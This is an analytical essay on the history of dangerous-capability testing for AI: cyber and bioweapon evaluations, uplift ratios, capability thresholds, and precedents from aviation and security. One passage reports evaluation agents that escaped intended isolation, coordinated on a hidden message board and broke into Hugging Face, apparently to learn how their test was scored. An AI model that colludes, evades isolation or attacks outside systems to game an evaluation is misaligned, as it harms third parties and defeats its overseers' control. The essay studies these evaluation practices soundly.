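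The evidence came from capture-the-flag contests, in which a player finds and exploits weaknesses in software set up for the purpose. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of the challenges in a set designed for high-school students to solving nearly all of them. On Cybench, a harder set, it solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, up from about 5% a year earlier. Anthropic's staff also wrote new challenges to make sure the model was not just remembering published answers.

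Claude still could not successfully attack simulated networks of about 50 computers on its own. When researchers gave it a set of specially built tools, it reproduced an attack similar to a well-known theft of personal data from a credit agency. Anthropic concluded that its models did not yet substantially raise the risk to national security, but predicted that future models might not need the tools.

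Seven months later, OpenAI's threat investigators reported that they had banned ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminals, Korean-language operators developing malware, and a Chinese-language group interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given any of them new offensive abilities. They mostly used AI to do their usual work a bit faster, and the models refused openly malicious requests. OpenAI could not see what they did elsewhere, and some had looked into using another company's model.

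The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic and OpenAI both thought that the models of 2025 added little to what a skilled attacker could do. But someone who had read only the threat report would have had reason to expect this to continue, while Anthropic's contest results gave grounds to expect a change because they measured several generations of models on the same problems.

The change came in 2026. In July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the Cybench challenges on its first attempt. According to the AI Security Institute's December report on Zero Energy, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network before April. By December, OpenAI's two Astra models were breaking into Zero Energy itself, though nobody was defending it. Anthropic had correctly forecast the direction of the change but gave no date, so its forecast can't be scored on timing.

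In July 2026 a real attack also came from an unexpected source. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

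The forecasters only partly foresaw this harm. They had expected models to become good at hacking, and some had considered that a model might cause harm without a malicious user. Shevlane and colleagues listed escaping to other computers among the abilities to test for, and ARC had tried to measure something similar in GPT-4. But the harm occurred while OpenAI was running a test for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had foreseen the ability but relied on isolation that did not hold.

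Ordinary enforcement would not have prevented the break-in, since there was no customer to ban. Skill at finding accounts that secretly work together might have helped. Investigators at social networks spend much of their time on this, and hundreds of agents using a hidden message board present a similar problem. METR's findings do not show whether anyone with that background was watching the agents.

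Unlike testers, threat investigators can learn which attackers exist and what they want. They do this by tracing suspicious activity to the people behind it, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes. Their work sometimes also shows that a forecast was too pessimistic. OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers were using it to run them. This estimate compares numbers of uses, so it is weak evidence about the money lost, but a company could not have learned it from a test.

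### Biological weapons

No event has tested the forecast for biological weapons. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had done worse than leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and, within a year, comfortably exceeded them. Claude was also better than human experts at planning some work with DNA, though worse at reading scientific figures.

Making a weapon takes much more than knowing the answers. In a small trial, novices with the model planned an attack somewhat better than novices without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The experts who questioned the model disagreed about how worrying it was. Anthropic concluded that Claude could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps, but that its models were getting closer to the threshold for stronger protections. Two months later it activated those protections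 for Claude Opus 4, although it could cite no attack.

The absence of an attack since then is weak evidence that the fear was exaggerated, and equally weak evidence that the precautions worked. There will probably be no attack if AI adds little to what a would-be attacker can do. There will probably be none for some years even if AI adds a lot, provided that very few people want to make such a weapon and those few also need equipment and practical skill. The precautions might have stopped someone, or nobody might have tried. It would take many years without an attack to rule out a small yearly chance of disaster, as the earlier arithmetic on empty samples showed.

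Before an attack could settle the argument, investigators would have to find out whether the attacker had used a model, which one, and whether it had provided something that a textbook could not. If the attacker had downloaded a model without filters, the case would show both that the danger was real and that one company's filters could not contain it.

Researchers would have to gather better evidence actively rather than wait for it. Trials could measure whether novices with a model succeed at harmless laboratory tasks that call for similar skills, which would be more informative than judging their written plans. Experts could review the requests that a company's classifiers have blocked and judge how many came from people who were both serious and close to succeeding. A company could also count the biology students and researchers its filters turn away, since the filters burden them whether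 or not the danger is real. Some of the evidence will remain secret. The American agency responsible for nuclear weapons has tested Claude's nuclear knowledge in a classified setting, so outsiders cannot check how well anyone's forecasts did there.

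## Could trust and safety have developed these assessments on its own?

The evidence is indirect because nobody can observe how the early 2020s would have gone without AI safety researchers. One approach is to consider what a capability assessment needs: a threat model that does not depend on an incident, experts in the relevant field, a model with its protections removed, a measure of uplift, a threshold, and somebody with the authority to delay a release. Trust-and-safety teams already had something close to a few of these.

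### The parts of an assessment

Moderators can write threat models, as Facebook's staff did when they mapped out almost 80 scenarios for one election. A threat model for weapons is a similar exercise that draws on different knowledge. Biochemist Rocco Casagrande, whose consultancy Gryphon Scientific tested Anthropic's model, described the method to a Senate forum (Casagrande, 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*). His staff followed the whole path to a biological attack, from choosing a pathogen to picking a target, and wrote several dozen questions about the gaps in knowledge that might stop an attacker. They did not need a case of someone using a chatbot this way. A trust-and-safety team could have learned to do the same, but someone would first have had to decide that biology was part of its job.

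Anthropic also lacked the necessary experts, so it approached Gryphon. Researchers who study AI alignment are no more likely than moderators to know how to grow a virus. Trust-and-safety teams already consulted outsiders about terrorism and child abuse, and they could have hired the same firm. Gryphon also wrote biosecurity policies for language models, which a policy team might well have wanted to buy. In a second project for Anthropic, Gryphon asked more than 20 biosecurity experts which kinds of misuse to prevent. Their answers went well beyond pandemics, and included collapsing an ecosystem and reconstructing information redacted from sensitive scientific documents.

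Moderators would have had more trouble getting a model with its protections removed. They work on a live service, and their job is to maintain its protections. A social network has no unprotected version for a moderator to ask for. At an AI company, the people who train the model control access to it. Trust-and-safety staff there could have asked them for a version without protections, and several at OpenAI seem to have helped attack GPT-4 before its release. Lack of a reason to ask for such a version was probably a bigger obstacle than lack of skill in using it.

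Measuring uplift takes a kind of experiment that ordinary red teaming does not include. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that a red-teaming exercise usually ends when the model produces something harmful, so nobody learns whether a person could have used it. To the usual comparison of people with and without the model, they would add a test of the model working alone. This shows whether the people who had the model contributed anything or only passed on its answer. The measure of uplift is a ratio:

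*U* = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means the model did not help. The weapons-planning trial for Claude Opus 4 produced a ratio of 2.53. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given someone a new ability.

Trust-and-safety teams could also have learned to run controlled experiments. Researchers who study how people use computers have run them for decades, though nearly always on harmless tasks, and platforms routinely test new features on some of their users. The AI companies were not especially good at running these experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for problems such as small samples and missing control groups.

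Moderators were also familiar with thresholds, since Facebook's rule for credible threats required three details out of four. But a capability threshold restricts the company rather than its users. Chris Painter, policy director of METR, traces the idea to early 2023, when METR formulated it with advisers including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (Painter, 2025, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*). In METR's version, a developer whose protections were not ready in time would stop advancing its models until the protections were ready.

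Painter's organisation advises companies on these policies, so he has a stake in how their history is told. But the dates fit his account: Anthropic published the first such policy that September. The companies had no secret method for choosing thresholds, and Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, notes that they published their early ones without explaining how they chose them. People who had spent years writing content rules could probably have drafted equally good thresholds if asked.

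Above all, trust-and-safety teams lacked the authority to delay a release. Google's staff pressed for action on stalking, and executives refused. Safety researchers did not have this authority either, since at OpenAI they advise and the company's leaders decide, but they had persuaded companies to make commitments in advance. Painter argues that executives tend to see safety work as "nice" but unrelated to the main business until a written commitment means it could hold up the next model. He says he has seen companies hire more safety and security staff as a result, though he gives no figures. Without such a commitment, a trust-and-safety team would have had to win the argument again for every product, usually after the company had set a launch date.

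### Why they did not do it first

The simplest explanation for why trust and safety teams didn't develop these assessments is that earlier models had no dangerous capabilities to find. Gryphon put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions of the model that simulated its performance several months or a year earlier. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande said that if his team had done its study in 2022, it would probably have concluded that the risk was low. It was therefore reasonable for a trust and safety team to ignore biological weapons in 2021.

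By the time models were worth testing, OpenAI's policy researchers were already organising tests of GPT-4. Trust-and-safety teams had almost no time to develop these assessments first, so the fact that they did not is weak evidence that they never would have.

Money explains some of the gap. Anthropic's biology project took a little over 150 hours with experts. At an assumed $500 an hour, their time would have cost about $75,000, excluding Anthropic's own staff and computing. An AI company could easily afford that, but a child-safety team with rising reports and a flat budget might not be able to. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that red teams are expensive and that smaller companies may buy the service from specialist firms. Even if a tight budget ruled out a large uplift trial, a team could still have asked a biologist to spend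 a few days with the model.

The law is a less convincing explanation. It restricts who may possess images of child sexual abuse, which makes it hard to share the data needed to test whether a model produces them. People who have worked under that law for years might be wary of making a model produce other forbidden material, but that law does not cover questions about viruses. A written finding that a model is dangerous could also hurt a company in court, but it would do so whichever department wrote it, so legal risk cannot explain why one group ran the tests and another did not.

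The remaining explanations are culture, meaning what people in a profession think to worry about, and role, meaning what their employer pays them to do. Moderators would spend their time on abuse by users under either explanation, so watching them work does not help us choose between the two.

Internal documents from 2020 to 2022 might show whether role or culture kept trust-and-safety staff at AI companies from developing these assessments. If staff proposed testing models for weapons capabilities and their managers told them it was someone else's job, the explanation is their role. If they were free to propose such tests and none of them thought of it, culture looks more likely. A company could also run an experiment in which it gives experienced moderators an unreleased model, a budget for experts and instructions to find the worst thing the model could do, then compares their threat models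 with those of safety researchers who had the same resources.

The workshops that Kelley and colleagues held are a rough version of this experiment. They support role over culture as the explanation, as does the uplift testing that Anthropic's Safeguards team now lists in its work. Neither is decisive, because the idea was already circulating by then and Anthropic may have hired a different kind of person for Safeguards. I think role explains more than culture, but the internal documents could easily change my mind.

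### The case against drawing the line

Some people in these fields would object to the comparison. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 researchers and practitioners to San Francisco to discuss safety and open AI models. The proceedings (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*) describe "disconnects" between trust and safety and responsible AI, a field concerned with harms such as bias. The two fields use different terms and classify harms differently, and their members learn and work in separate organisations. The proceedings also describe trust and safety moving from mostly reactive moderation towards preventing harm through design. On this view, the two fields have been working on neighbouring parts of one problem, so it makes little sense to ask what either could have done alone.

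Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research think AI red teaming closely resembles early content moderation. Both began with employees relying on their own sense of what was harmful, and both dealt with hate speech, self-harm and child abuse. They also write that the outside experts who tested GPT-4 came primarily from trust and safety and cybersecurity. That is hard to reconcile with the thirteen fields OpenAI named, which include chemistry and nuclear risk, although OpenAI did not say how many experts came from each. If they are right, trust and safety contributed more to the first capability tests than OpenAI's credits suggest.

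François and colleagues also think the debate has focused too much on malicious people. Many current harms come from careless use of immature systems, such as transcription software that adds imaginary treatments to medical records. They argue that nobody can tell whether an AI system is safe without knowing what it is for. The GPT-4o update showed that this is a fair criticism of capability tests.

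The convening also suggests what a programme without catastrophic-risk researchers might have looked like. The participants concentrated on unintentional harm and on misuse by people with little skill, and left highly capable attackers for later. "Indiscriminate weapons" is one entry in a list of content categories that also includes hate and defamation. The tests they list for these categories mostly check whether a model refuses bad requests or whether a trick can make it comply.

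They had good reasons for this choice. They wanted to help developers with their existing problems, and others were already studying catastrophic misuse. But I suspect weapons would have entered a trust-and-safety programme in much the same way, as one more kind of answer a model should not give.

### How aviation and computer security learned to look ahead

Other fields have moved from studying past failures to searching for future ones. In 1951, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted its first standards for investigating accidents. It did not publish its *Safety Management Manual* until 2006. The 2013 edition distinguished reactive methods, which study accidents and incidents, from predictive methods, which gather data to identify what might go wrong.

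Disasters drove some of this. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the American government opened a confidential system, run by NASA, for crews to report near misses. As flying became safer, airlines also had fewer accidents to learn from and needed other evidence.

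So aviation safety, a profession built around investigating accidents, did learn to anticipate them, but it took about half a century. Even its predictive methods rely heavily on records of ordinary flights, which work because next year's flights will be much like this year's. An AI company can't assume that its next model will be much like its current one. Long before airlines adopted predictive safety management, aviation also had engineers, separate from its accident investigators, who tested new aircraft before they carried passengers.

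Computer security looks like a more encouraging precedent at first. Gillespie and colleagues trace the term "red team" to the American military, which had some of its own people play the enemy in war games. Computer security later adopted the practice. The military was paying people to attack its own computers by the early 1970s, and in 1974 the US Air Force published an account of breaking into Multics, an operating system designed with security in mind. The military had secrets to protect and a rival who would want them, so it had reason to test its defenses without waiting for a theft.

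Software companies were much slower. The Code Red and Nimda worms, which spread through Microsoft's customers' machines in 2001, led Microsoft, the largest software company, to reorganise its work around security in 2002. Authorised attack testing was about thirty years old by then. Microsoft began releasing patches monthly in 2003 and first offered cash rewards for reporting flaws in 2013.

Computer security is the better precedent for AI, and there the people thinking about an enemy began testing decades before the people repairing products made it routine. The comparison is imperfect in two ways. Someone who breaks into a computer proves that the flaw exists, whereas someone testing whether a model helps with weapons has to stop well short of making a weapon. A company can also patch software after finding a flaw, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

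### What the White House asked for in July 2023

Perhaps governments would have demanded capability tests even if no safety researcher had suggested them. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to test whether their models could make it easier to develop weapons, help someone find and exploit software flaws, control physical systems, or copy themselves. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it notable that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, so the government was asking about systems the public had not yet used.

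In the same document, the companies promised to share information about trust-and-safety risks and, as a separate item, about dangerous capabilities. Their promise to empower trust-and-safety teams came under a heading about bias, privacy and other societal risks. The officials who negotiated the text evidently did not see weapons testing as mainly a trust-and-safety job.

The companies' voluntary commitments to the White House created real but fairly weak demand for these assessments, because they contained no capability threshold and no promise to delay a model that failed a test. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on their public disclosures and found that their performance varied widely.

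The demand was also not independent of safety researchers. Anthropic wrote that it had been "pleased to advocate for" the commitments as well as join them, and its *Red teaming and model evaluations* says the company supported including red teaming. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress that the company had briefed officials on its biology results and that all of them had found the results "disquieting," according to Fox News. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 in most of the same areas, so the government was partly asking companies to do what one of them had already done.

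Influence may have begun earlier. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a White House adviser, hired staff who later pushed for policies Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit whose funder was a major investor in Anthropic. The article takes a critical view, and Matheny left the White House in June 2022, more than a year before the commitments. He had also founded a university centre on security and technology, which shows how hard it is to separate the safety researchers from the security experts.

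The line about models that "self-replicate" is the best evidence of the researchers' influence. No platform or biosecurity agency had much reason to think of self-replication, but METR had focused its early tests on it, and METR's staff had tested GPT-4 for it while they were part of ARC. The lines about weapons and hacking are weaker evidence, because governments have worried about both for decades. I suspect that without the researchers, officials would still have asked about weapons and hacking, but later than July 2023, and that they would not have asked about self-replication.

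### Three histories without safety researchers

If the AI safety community had never existed, there might have been fewer capable models to test in 2023. People worried about AI risk founded Anthropic, and Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT. The estimates below assume that models would have improved at the same pace anyway, which makes the comparison simpler but less realistic.

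If trust-and-safety teams had been left to themselves, with no major incident or government pressure, they would probably have checked quite early whether models refused to give weapons instructions, since a rule against such instructions is an obvious one to write. Someone would then have noticed that reviewers could not tell whether an answer about viruses was correct, and might have called in a biologist. I expect that moving from there to testing models without safeguards and comparing them with search engines would have taken several years longer than it did.

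Trust and safety would have developed tests of hacking sooner than tests of biology. AI companies employ security staff who already think like attackers, and a model that finds flaws in real software soon attracts attention. Companies might never have promised to stop development at a certain threshold, because that required outsiders willing to ask a company to restrict itself.

With a delay of several years, the tests would have given little or no warning. If serious biology tests had begun three years after OpenAI started testing GPT-4, they would have begun in August 2025, three months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

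A serious incident would have sped up the development of these assessments considerably, provided that investigators could trace the harm to a model. After the Christchurch attack, platforms were using a new emergency protocol within seven months, and the American reporting system for pilots opened less than two years after the TWA crash. A large theft carried out with an AI model might have led to tests of models' hacking abilities about as quickly.

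For some harms, responding after the first incidents would be soon enough. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, where early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection before the losses became enormous. With a pandemic, the first incident could itself be catastrophic. Companies also tend to prepare for the kind of harm they have just suffered, as Facebook did after 2016, so an attack on a bank would have given them little reason to test their models for dangerous biological capabilities.

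Without the safety researchers, pressure from national security agencies is the most plausible way these assessments would have developed. The expertise already existed. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, taking a dozen test tubes to a White House briefing. The tubes held the unassembled ingredients for a possible pandemic virus, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Gryphon Scientific also offered to assess biological misuse of language models for an American intelligence research programme. In November 2023, the Center for Health Security (2023) gathered 51 people from AI companies, security agencies and research groups to discuss AI and biological risk.

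If agencies had pushed for them, tests for weapons and hacking might have arrived only a year or two late. But some of the evidence for this comes from events that this counterfactual excludes. Anthropic had initiated the contact with Gryphon, and officials had heard its warnings before the November meeting. Agencies would also have had trouble getting access to unreleased models if nobody at an AI company had wanted the tests.

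*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives some idea of what a regime led by security agencies would look like. It directs agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the head of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. The order does not allow the government to require a licence, and its testing provisions do not mention biology or models that copy themselves.

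Officials issued the order in response to a demonstrated ability rather than a disaster, which is encouraging for this version of history. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that plans for the order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that seemed able to find flaws in much of the world's software. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government completed the testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. But the June order had already set a 60-day deadline, so the breaches cannot have been the original reason for the framework.

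Even this regime drew partly on the safety researchers' work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected it to build on existing government tests, which the Biden administration had set up to mirror the AI safety institutes abroad. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found the same in October. This secrecy would have made it hard for outside researchers to correct the framework's mistakes.

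Government attention can also lapse. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the White House removed the entire staff of its pandemic preparedness office and revived the office only when Ebola was spreading in Africa. Senator Mark Warner complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Agencies that depend on a president's interest might have started capability tests at about the right time, then dropped them before the models became dangerous.
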